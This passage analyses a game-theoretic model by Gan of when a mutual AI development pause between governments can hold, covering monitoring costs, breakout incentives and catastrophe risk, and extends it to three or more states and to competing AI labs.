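The game's most questionable assumption is that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it against its rival straight away. If the baseline follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited for the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's frozen position. The leader would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast. If only finishing first mattered, a breakout by this follower would not be decisive, and its shrinking catch-up time would not limit the agreement.

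Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the value the model assumes governments place on survival and control. The results also depend on how dangerous governments believe a race to be, and more alarm about AI does not always make an agreement easier to keep. In the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, which is so high that the leader would not resume development even if it discovered a breakout, so its threat to resume is empty at first. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If a race carried a 28% risk instead, the pause would be worth so little that cooperation would end almost immediately.

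The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. In the baseline, it uses up 57% of each government's gain from cooperating on the first day. Plan A expects inspection hardware to be much cheaper than that implies. According to 80,000 Hours, it would cost single-digit billions of dollars initially and then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But Gan counts only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn a country's secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A realistic total could be well above or below the baseline.

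Gan also assumes that the cost of monitoring stays constant as compute grows. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that, to rule out a hidden cluster of a given size, inspectors must account for a larger share of all chips as the total rises. The added cost would shorten the agreement further. On the other hand, a cheating state in Gan's game runs its usual full-speed programme, while the essay reports a colleague's estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, perhaps a twentieth of what China has. A project that small would take longer to catch up, but it would also be harder to detect.

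The game covers a single round of decisions in which every finding of cheating is correct and a state that starts cheating cannot stop. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder. The conditions show when a pause could hold, but not whether governments would choose it over racing.

A mutual pause helps much more if the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other's AI. In that case, a 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If both countries' programmes run to completion, the same pause lowers it only from 99% to 79%.

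### An extension to three or more states

Gan models only two countries. The calculations below extend the same conditions to more states and are not results from the paper.

If all members use the same level of monitoring, it has to be high enough to deter the state with the strongest temptation relative to its response window, and low enough that the state that gains least from the pause will still accept it. As long as the existing members' payoffs stay the same, a new member can make these conditions harder to meet but never easier. Suppose a third country joined the baseline pair with as much compute as the leader and a six-month lag. Deterring it would require 0.086 findings a month, but the highest rate that all three would accept is 0.056.

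A third contender also changes the payoffs. If three equal states each expect a third of the control and the other inputs stay the same, a pause is worth 1.9 to each state and a race is worth 0.6, while an unanswered breakout is still worth 3.2. The critical window rises to 14.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the baseline cost. The threat to restart becomes doubtful, because racing is now worth no more than waiting. With four equal states, a race is worth 0.4, and a state that discovered a breakout would rather wait than race.

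Sharing the cost of inspections could offset part of this. If three states split the bill that two would have paid, each pays 18 per unit of monitoring instead of 27. The critical window then falls to 9.6 months, and cooperation can last until about month 8 if the windows shrink the way the baseline follower's does. This assumes the third state adds no sites to inspect. Members could also monitor the state most tempted to break the pause more closely, or cover a reluctant state's costs, as rich countries did under the Montreal Protocol.

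*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between AI companies. As the number of labs grows, each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take customers from. In the calibrated example, two labs each put 11% of their compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases with up to five labs.

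If a race among states became more dangerous in the same way, they would gain more from a pause. With three equal states and a 50% chance of catastrophe in a race, the critical window falls from 14.4 months to 10.8 even without cost-sharing, which is short enough for an agreement to start. But a race would then be worth less than 0.4 to each state, while waiting would still be worth 0.6. A state that discovered a breakout would therefore have no reason to carry out its threat to restart, so monitoring alone could not deter a breakout.
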